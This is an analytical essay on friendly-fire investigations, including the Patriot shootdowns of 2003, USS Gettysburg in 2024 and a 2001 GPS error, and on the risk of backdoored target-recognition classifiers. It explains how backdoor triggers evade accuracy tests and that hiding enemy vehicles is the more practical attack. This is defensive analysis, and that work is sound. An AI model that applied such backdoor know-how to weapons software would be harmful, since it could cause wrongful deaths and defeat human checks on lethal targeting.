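# Friendly-fire investigations and the risk of backdoored classifiers in lethal targeting

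## How targets are labelled and what a backdoor would change

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. It killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Persian Gulf War, or 24 per cent, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Where good records existed for earlier wars, the Office found that friendly fire caused at least 10 per cent of losses, far more than the rate of about 2 per cent that military writers had long quoted. On 4 December 2026 American forces shot down one of their own F-16s in the Middle East (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es that March, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg had shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. Two days after the F-16 was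 shot down, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

A classifier is software that sorts inputs into labelled categories, and a backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone puts into it during training or supply. The software works normally until its input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, and then it gives the label the attacker wants. Researchers have planted many backdoors in laboratories, but no public record shows one in a fielded weapon or a death that one caused. This is only weakly reassuring, because armed forces keep targeting software secret and a single wrong label from a backdoor would look much like an ordinary mistake. The risk therefore has to be judged from related evidence, and that judgement depends on where a label enters the decision to fire and what other steps come between the label and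 the shot.

### One radar track from detection to firing

The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, is a convenient example because *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) lays out its decision cycle. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. Suppose a single, unexpected aircraft flies towards a Patriot battery.

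Detection uses radar echoes to report only that something is there. An operator may dismiss the blip as clutter, and the process stops there. Tracking joins successive echoes into one moving object with a position, height, speed and heading. An operator who doubts the track can compare it with another radar's picture. A tracking fault affects every later step, because those steps use the track rather than the radar echoes.

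Classification uses a target's track and the character of its radar echoes to assign it a type: aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, or anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars). In a Patriot, the computer does this. The crew can query the result, and the Army began teaching crews how to do so after Patriot units shot down a British and an American jet in 2003. Identification then labels the target friend, hostile or unknown, based on its type, any reply to an electronic challenge, and whatever the crew and its headquarters know about friendly flights. That outside knowledge gives people their best chance of catching a wrong type.

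The decision to fire depends on that identity and on the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a force may shoot. A hostile identity is not enough, since the target may be out of range. The crew, the battalion headquarters above it, or the Air Force authority that grants permission to engage can hold fire. Once the launcher fires, the missile steers to its target, and an operator can still abort it in flight if there is time. The last step is assessment, a judgement based on the radar picture after the intercept about whether to shoot again. Assessment can only prevent a second shot, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the first shot from a modern weapon is often fatal, whereas a shooter in earlier wars could sometimes notice the mistake and stop.

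The Office also noted that most friendly fire comes at the end of a chain of mistakes, so correct information at any one link can break the chain. In a computer simulation of land combat that the Office cites, friendly fire disappeared when forces had either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect identification. Real forces have neither, but the same reasoning applies to a backdoor. A false label leads to a death only if every later check fails to catch it, which is most likely when those checks rely on the same label.

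### What it is and whose it is

Classifying a target is easily confused with identifying it as friend or enemy. The Office describes a soldier working out whether a blob in a thermal sight is a rock or a vehicle, then whether it is wheeled or tracked, a tank or a personnel carrier, and foreign-built or American. Even a soldier who gets all of this right may not know whose side the vehicle is on. In the Gulf War, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq and France flew the same French-built aircraft.

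Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a direct test of which side a target is on. An interrogator on an aircraft, ship or battery sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on the target returns a coded answer. The American Mark XIIA system has a military-only mode that encrypts both, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. A correct answer is strong evidence that the target is a friend, but silence doesn't prove it is an enemy, because it could be a neutral or a friend whose transponder has failed. IFF is also of little use until nearly every friendly platform in the area carries it, and in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment found that American ground vehicles were about fifty years behind aircraft in this respect.

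Identification friend or foe (IFF) signals do not pass through an image classifier, so tampering with the classifier does not affect them. A friendly pilot with a working transponder can still show that the aircraft is friendly, provided that a person or a program compares the transponder's reply with the classifier's label.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that labels objects in radar, infrared or visual sensor data. It needs no cooperation from the target, so unlike IFF it can identify an enemy. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes ATR as already routine in Ukraine. ATR mostly identifies the type of object, and someone must then infer which side it belongs to, for example by assuming that only the enemy drives a certain tank. If the type is wrong, the error carries over into that inference. If the model is trained to label objects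 directly as "friendly" or "enemy", it makes the inference itself, and a crew cannot inspect it.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each shot, whereas with a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. The Patriot has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

American policy makes the same distinction. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* stresses that the classification does not depend on technical sophistication. A weapon counts as fully autonomous, or "out of the loop", if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum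 of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. The following month, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people routinely conflate the categories.

If a system wrongly labels a target hostile and the operator does nothing, the system holds fire when the operator is in the loop and fires when the operator is on the loop. But these categories describe what operators have the power to do, which may differ from what they do. An operator who approves every recommendation without checking is only nominally in the loop. Psychologists use the terms overtrust and automation bias for accepting a machine's output without the checking that its reliability calls for. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

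### Backdoors and the things they resemble

Two numbers describe a backdoor, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define both. Clean accuracy is the probability that a model *f* gives an ordinary input *x* its correct label *y*:

CA = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ]

Attack success rate is the probability that the model gives the attacker's target label *t* once the input carries the trigger, written *T*(*x*):

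ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* ]

Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both be high at once, which makes a backdoor hard to notice. In an invented example, tampering lowers a recogniser's clean accuracy from 95 per cent to 94.8 per cent and gives it an attack success rate of 98 per cent. A buyer who tests it on 1,000 ordinary images should expect about 52 errors instead of 50, a difference far smaller than the chance variation between one set of test images and another. The test does not reveal the backdoor because none of the images contains the trigger.

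Several other things produce a wrong label, and an investigator would need to tell them apart.

| Cause | What happens | Would an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model meets a hard or unfamiliar input and gets it wrong; there is no attacker | Yes, if the test inputs resemble those in the field |
| Adversarial example | An attacker alters the input so as to fool an unmodified model | No; it takes deliberate attack testing |
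| Jammed or spoofed sensor | An attacker corrupts the signal before it reaches the model | No; the model itself may be sound |
| Backdoor | An attacker alters the model before use, and the trigger later appears in its input | No, unless the test inputs happen to contain the trigger |

The attacks also require different kinds of access. An adversarial example requires influence over the input at the time of use. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though control of the source code or the model's parameters can also let an attacker insert a backdoor. The attacker must therefore reach the model before deployment and then get the trigger in front of the sensor months or years later. This is a real obstacle, but a smaller one when developers build on models that others have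 trained, a practice that NIST says is growing.

In principle, investigators could separate the causes by replaying the recorded sensor data through a clean model, one that a trusted team had trained on trusted data. A wrong label caused by a backdoor should disappear, while one caused by a spoofed signal will probably remain because the recording itself is false. Adversarial examples and ordinary errors are harder to distinguish this way, since either may or may not carry over from one model to another. The test also requires that someone kept the input and the exact version of the software, and one crash gives investigators only one wrong label to work with.

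### Two directions of error

Identification can fail in two ways. A friend or neutral can be labelled "hostile", or an enemy can be labelled "friendly" or "harmless". Only a friend labelled hostile leads to friendly fire. A neutral labelled hostile may also be killed, but that is a civilian-harm case. An enemy labelled harmless gets through the defences.

Measures against one error tend to increase the other. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with a curve. As precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest at some intermediate level of precaution. After the Gulf War, some critics alleged that strict identification rules had spared an Iraqi fighter that went on to shoot down an American jet. The Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile was more likely to have shot it down.

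The rules of engagement determine how much damage a false label can do. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can prove that it is friendly or at least no threat, so a faulty classifier does harm merely by failing to recognise a friend. Fighters defending a wide area presume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until positive evidence shows otherwise, and a classifier can provide that evidence by confidently reporting a false enemy type. Tank crews lean towards the rule used by the carrier's fighters, because the tank that shoots first has a large advantage. They also want less certainty before firing when they perceive more danger.

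For an attacker, a backdoor that hides an enemy vehicle looks more practical than one that gets friendly forces shot. To hide a vehicle, the attacker puts the trigger on something they already own. To get friendly forces shot, the attacker needs the trigger to appear on or near them, on equipment the attacker does not control, unless the trigger is a natural feature already present there. Abbasi and colleagues list natural attributes among the known kinds of trigger, so this is still possible. A backdoor that hides enemy vehicles would also not lead to a friendly-fire investigation.

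### Reading the neighbouring evidence

Friendly-fire investigations examine real deaths and decisions made in fear, and the good ones reconstruct each step. They can show how a false label got past trained people. They can also reveal what might be called an unplanned trigger, a feature or condition that nobody planted but that reliably produced a wrong label or aim point. They can't show how likely a backdoor attack is. They do show that misidentification is only one cause of friendly fire. An Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam attributed 45 per cent to poor coordination and 26 per cent to mistaken identity, so a flawless classifier would not have prevented most of them.

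Friendly-fire investigations start from failures, so they are a poor guide to what works. Near misses and exercises fill some of that gap because they include errors that a person or system caught. But records of near misses are incomplete, and crews in exercises know that the missiles are not real.

Experiments on people using an identification aid allow controlled comparisons, which accidents do not. The researcher sets how often the aid is wrong and measures how often people follow it anyway. The participants are usually safe, rested and sitting at a screen, so the results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size in combat.

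Experiments that plant triggers in target recognisers measure clean accuracy and attack success directly, and they can establish that an attack is technically possible on a given kind of image, but they don't include a crew, IFF or rules of engagement. Many also add the trigger digitally, whereas physical triggers, as Abbasi and colleagues report, are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A success rate from altered image files is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a prediction of success in the field. Tests for hidden triggers can find the kinds of backdoor their designers had in mind, but finding none does not prove that a model has no backdoor. Many established tools that do well against a fixed, reusable patch struggle when the trigger changes from one input to the next.

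Accounts of AI targeting in use are the most relevant evidence. They can show how many targets a system proposes, how long a person spends on each, and which checks remain. Most come from officials with a policy to defend or from journalists with anonymous sources. They almost never include the model's inputs and outputs for a particular strike, which anyone looking for a backdoor would need.

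## Air-defence crews that shot at their own side

Air defence has some of the best-documented cases of people having about a minute to act on a false picture from a machine. Patriot crews shot down two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024. No published finding mentions tampering in these cases, and none involved a trained neural network. Patriot's computer sorted radar tracks by fixed criteria programmed by engineers. But a backdoor would put crews in much the same position, with a wrong picture on their screens and nothing there to show that it was wrong.

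### The Tornado that matched a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The lead aircraft returned safely, but a Patriot missile hit the other, ZG710, at just under 18,000 feet as it began its descent, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The RAF held a Board of Inquiry in parallel with the US Army's investigations, and the British Ministry of Defence published the Board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

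The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar began to track the Tornado. Their display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the Board found that they had complied with the rules in force at the time.

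The Board named eight contributory factors but did not rank them. It was more definite about some than others when it described what would have happened without them, which gives a rough idea of their weight.

The classification criteria come earliest in the targeting chain. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and ZG710 met them when it began descending towards the base. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat Iraq actually posed.

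This is a fairly pure example of an unplanned trigger. The computer applied fixed rules, so it should have given the same label to any aircraft that flew the same profile with a silent transponder. The lead Tornado returned to the same base unharmed, presumably because its transponder replied. The Board could identify the cause with some confidence because it could compare the criteria with the aircraft's flight data. A neural network trained on radar tracks has no such list of criteria, so investigators would have to replay the recorded track many times with small changes and infer which feature had mattered.

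Three of the eight factors concern IFF or the instructions about it. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working. An RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft also logged no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and further work showed that the cockpit might give no warning of some such failures. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The Board also judged the instructions to aircrew about operating without IFF misleading.

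The Patriot battery also had an IFF problem. Its Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board held that this made the accident more probable, but it is hard to say by how much. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either, and the missing codes would have been a greater danger to later aircraft than to this one.

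The missile symbol and the unanswered IFF challenge seemed to the crew to be two signs confirming that the track was hostile, but the computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply in choosing the symbol. Suppose, for illustration, that silence multiplies the odds of a track being hostile by ten. A crew that counts it once in the symbol and again as a separate check will multiply the odds by a hundred, based on one observation. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. The Board's finding fits that description. In its most definite statement about any of the eight factors, it concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

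The Board was nearly as definite about firing doctrine and training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had completed their training, but it covered generic threats rather than those particular to Iraq, and it did not cover how to recognise a false alarm. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026), quotes an American Patriot platoon leader who complained that the simulated air battles were so busy that they only taught people to react. The doctrine existed because waiting is the wrong response to a real anti-radiation missile. Its value depended on how likely such a missile was, and Shukla thinks nobody had reason to expect one in that area.

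Under the rules of engagement, the crew could fire in self-defence once the computer had classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Board found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft misclassified in this way. The rules also gave the crew no reason to question whether the classification was plausible.

People elsewhere might have asked that question, but the battery was largely cut off from them because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The Board considered that the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friend, even without a working transponder, if they had had a wider view of the airspace. It suspected that the same isolation had made the Mode 1 codes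 harder to obtain. The remaining factor was the Tornado's route, which kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to the base. The planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were and which way their missiles would fly, and a route that did so might have kept the aircraft clear.

Most of the remedies addressed IFF failures that gave the crew no warning. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning came on in every failure mode.

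Between the two Patriot shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery's radar in southern Iraq after the jet's warning equipment indicated that a radar had locked on to it. The missile damaged the radar and injured nobody. The warning was accurate, but the pilot mistook the friendly radar for an enemy one.

### A second look that fired the missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check the computer before it engaged anything. According to Hawley, Patriot units stayed in automatic, on-the-loop mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could choose a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley calls this a "second look".

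On 2 April 2003 a Patriot system falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At the battalion command post the tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired when the launchers came up. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

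The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker for the last part of the flight. The seeker searched the area where the ballistic missile should have been and found a US Navy F/A-18C. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

In Hawley's reconstruction, the false label belonged to a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor hit an F/A-18 that nobody had labelled as anything. This makes the case quite different from the Tornado's, though the two are usually mentioned together. A working transponder on the F/A-18 had no obvious way of affecting the outcome, because the crew were not making a decision about the F/A-18. Before the launchers were ready to fire, they needed other evidence about the supposed ballistic missile, such as a report from another radar or a launch warning. A classifier that reports targets that do not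 exist could therefore lead to the deaths of friendly forces even when their identification equipment works perfectly.

The second look failed because commanders had tied it to launcher status rather than to the decision to fire. While the launchers were on standby, nothing could fire until a person acted, which amounts to having a human in the loop. But a crew may change launcher status for other reasons. Once somebody did so, the system went back to firing automatically unless someone stopped it, and it already had a target. Asking the director "fire" or "do not fire" at that point would at least have shown that a decision was due.

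An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had acted as the Army trained them to, encouraged by their commanders and by a widespread but mistaken belief that the system was reliable. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

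The Army board had a point, because the power to abort a missile in flight means little if nobody is expected to use it. But the director had just given a seemingly harmless order, and would have had to notice the launch, understand why it had happened and reject the computer's track within the missile's short flight. Hawley does not set out the board's evidence, so it is hard to judge how clear it was. His objection seems right at least about prevention, because a reprimand might make the next director more careful, but "ready" would still mean "fire" whenever the batteries were in automatic mode.

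The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, overcorrected by barring them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so Patriot was in practice out of action. It did not fire again in the campaign, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

### What the reviews made of Patriot

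In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published the summary of its review, *Patriot System Performance*. Patriot had engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It weighed this record against the two shootdowns and the F-16's attack, and identified three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises before the war. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's ships had much less of a shared picture of the airspace than people tended to assume. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and crews learned to trust its software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the attack was light and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

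By the panel's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. Some 60 Patriot fire units were deployed, and together they observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The panel noted that with so many observations, even a very rare fault could produce a shootdown.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate looks very low per sortie but high per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. At that rate, a tester who flew 500 friendly sorties past the system would have had a roughly 98 per cent chance of seeing no shootdown. But Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. (He describes all 11 as engagements of ballistic missiles, although the crew took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile.) Someone deciding whether to accept a hostile label needs a figure like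 the second, because it covers the cases in which Patriot engaged a target. An accuracy test on ordinary traffic gives something closer to the first.

Anti-radiation missiles were an extreme case. If the enemy fires none, every "anti-radiation missile" label is false, however rarely the classifier makes the mistake. The Board of Inquiry advised basing the criteria on the threat from Iraq, which would in effect build this fact into the computer. Crews could have used it too if somebody had told them.

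The Army asked for its own assessment in 2004. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, sent a message asking how to establish vigilance at the proper time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The message reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, who told the laboratory's director that the shootdowns had not surprised him. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with Patriot's automatic mode. A senior warrant officer from the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

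His argument starts with the origin of the automatic mode, which its designers adapted from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been in the way, and the tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft of every kind, where tracks are far easier to confuse. Its logic was also "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

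This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army was very pleased with it. Over the next decade the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and told them to trust the system without question. It took the lack of accidents as evidence that the system was reliable, but this was weak evidence because the war had offered few chances for the fault to show.

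The assessment concluded that the Army had trusted the automation naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. Laboratory studies of overtrust support these conclusions, though Hawley's evidence comes from a real system and decades of watching its crews. He thinks people are very poor at supervising automation. They must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then, when something does, rebuild their understanding of the whole situation in time to overrule the computer. Training made this worse. The Army's own board criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and Hawley adds that crews trained this way become brittle in the same sense as the software.

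Hawley isn't opposed to automation, and accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack would overwhelm human operators. He wants users to accept that the system can be wrong and to build trust in it step by step, as they learn from experience when it is right. He also wants training to confront them with hard cases. After 2003 the Army added further oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like the two shootdowns in its training. But in 2017 Hawley still considered training times too short, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

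Hawley was an insider whose earlier warning the Army had ignored, which may have coloured his account. He says his field can predict the kinds of error that will happen much better than their timing or number. His account also does not quite fit the Tornado shootdown. He traces both shootdowns to the decision to use Patriot in automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew who assessed the track and launched the missile. The public accounts do not fully establish how much control the crew had over that launch. Their control may have made little difference when the label was false, because they had been taught to trust the label and the rules treated it as sufficient grounds to fire.

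### USS Gettysburg

The third shootdown was by a ship with newer equipment and better connections than the Patriot battery in Kuwait. USS Gettysburg has the Aegis system, which links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. In December 2024 it was responsible for the air defence of the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group. At about 23:25 GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), it fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, heavily redacted.

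The group had carried out its first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with cruise missiles and drones sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The ships and jets spent several hours defending themselves. By 23:00 nearly all the aircraft had landed. Those still in the air included a few fighters on defensive patrol and the Super Hornets that had been refuelling them.

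The cruiser should have been able to identify these jets as friendly through IFF, in its current encrypted form (Mode 5), and through Link 16, the data link that allied ships and aircraft share, over which each jet reports its own position and identity. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 that evening, according to Air Force Times. Shukla calculates from the watch officer's logbook that Mode 5 averaged 11 faults a day during the previous week, when a system working to specification should have none. Five more failures and resets followed in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required fully working IFF on every American ship.

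TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of faults, which includes stale IFF data, Mode 5 replies that the display did not show, and replies that the ship failed to match with tracks from the network that ships and aircraft use to share radar data. With either of the last two faults, a friendly aircraft can answer its challenge correctly, yet the people deciding whether to shoot it may see no reply.

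The operators in the cruiser's combat information centre, from which the crew fight the ship, had also just changed shift, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because the ship's helicopter was landing. The radar on the group's E-2D early-warning aircraft also had problems. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown". According to Air Force Times, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that the contacts were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles.

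According to Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected the two tracks at 23:23 and announced the first engagement, in self-defence, at 23:24. The second missile followed about 40 seconds later. The lead jet was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers recovered both. The crew of the trailing jet, about five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners and manoeuvred. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

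The Gettysburg's crew had about as much time as the Patriot crew had in 2003, but the error arose differently. As far as the published accounts go, the equipment failed to label the jets as friendly, rather than labelling them as hostile, and the crew judged them to be cruise missiles based on what they expected to see. The investigators, in a phrase quoted by Air Force Times, wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Because the crew thought IFF was working, "unknown" seemed to rule out a friendly aircraft. Had they known that IFF was failing several times a night, they would have learned very little about the two contacts from that label.

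If a force has just been under attack and believes that its own aircraft have landed, a backdoor might therefore lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft by making the classifier withhold the friendly label, without labelling the aircraft hostile.

People on the carrier, as well as on the cruiser, might have stopped the shooting. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the Gettysburg had called an enemy cruise missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have overruled the cruiser but gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that some calls to cease fire did go out, but people ignored or did not hear them.

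The group operated under command by negation, the Navy's term for letting a subordinate commander act on his own judgement unless a superior forbids it. This resembles human supervision of an on-the-loop weapon, with the cruiser in the machine's place. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force whose links and identification systems all work, and that known faults should have led to tighter control. The strike group staff did not know about the faults because the reports had not reached them. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the investigators' finding that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard if only 40 seconds separated the two missiles. The almost five minutes are harder to excuse, because the Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly aircraft.

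Air Force Times describes that third jet as targeted but not fired on. The published accounts do not explain why the cruiser held fire, and many of the investigation's conclusions are redacted. This gap is serious because the reason might be a check that worked, a late cease-fire order, or merely the jet's position, and the lesson would be different in each case.

The Navy's accounts differ on the role of equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up when they see a mistake), and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but then describes the IFF malfunction. The investigation itself, as quoted by TWZ, lists the faults in IFF and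 in Link 16's position reports among the circumstances. Navy officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

There is still good evidence for human causes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. A planned ten-day group exercise was cut to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike, and her crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. Those slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters, which would have told the crew whom to expect back and when. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn during the evening that strike jets had joined the defence, and he called his superiors to object.

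The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy had already relieved him in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Hawley's complaint about hindsight has some force here too, since the captain was working from a poor picture that his team could not correct. His position differed from the tactical director's, however, because the Gettysburg's faults had been recorded in a logbook on his own ship for at least a week, and the investigators held that he had been able to understand and reduce the danger they posed.

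The logbook showed the fault occurring 11 times a day, and the crew had apparently become used to resetting the equipment and carrying on. After the shootdown the Navy discovered that the IFF problem also affected other ships, including some that weren't cruisers. An officer told reporters that it was "across the board" in the surface fleet and that software changes were under way. Many ships had the same weakness because they ran identical software, and their crews had each been living with it separately. A backdoor in a widely used classifier would spread in the same way, but it would produce no logbook entries while dormant.

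### The losses of 2026

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and the published findings appear to go little further than that. Without an account of what the Kuwaiti crews saw, how the jets' IFF performed or how long anyone had to decide, the incident can't be compared usefully with the Patriot or Gettysburg cases.

Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) reports that US Central Command's initial assessment attributes the loss of the F-16 on 4 December to friendly fire. The other party was an American aircraft, not a ground-based air-defence unit. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, reports that the F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched several drones and missiles at shipping and American forces, and that the pilot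 ejected and was in good condition. Officials have not identified the other aircraft, explained how it came to target the F-16, or said whether it fired a weapon.

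## Air attacks on friendly troops and helicopters

In five well-known cases between 1994 and 2014, American aircraft attacked friendly forces because a person made the error directly or trusted a simple device, such as a satellite-navigation receiver or a camera. These cases are easier to analyse than the air-defence cases, where a computer assembled the picture that misled the crew. In two of them, the equipment would have misled anyone who used it in the same way, so they are unplanned triggers in the full sense. In the other three, the condition that investigators blamed made an error more likely, but another crew might have got it right.

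### A receiver that showed its own position

In December 2001 an American special forces team fighting north of Kandahar alongside Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader, called for an air strike on a Taliban outpost. A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb that steers itself by satellite to whatever coordinates it receives. It landed on a command post that the Americans shared with Karzai's men. Loeb (2002) reported in the Washington Post that it killed three American soldiers and injured 20. A soldier on the ground told PBS that the bomb had fallen about two kilometres short and that the survivors took three or four hours to work out that it was American.

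The bomb had worked properly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, defence officials concluded that an airman with the team had changed the batteries in a GPS unit and not re-entered the target's coordinates. The unit automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and the airman radioed those coordinates to the aircraft.

The battery change is a clear example of an unplanned trigger. Anyone who changed the batteries and read out the screen would have made the same error. The screen looked normal, and the numbers were not obviously wrong, because two points 2.2 kilometres apart on a north-south line differ by only about one minute of latitude, or a sixtieth of a degree.

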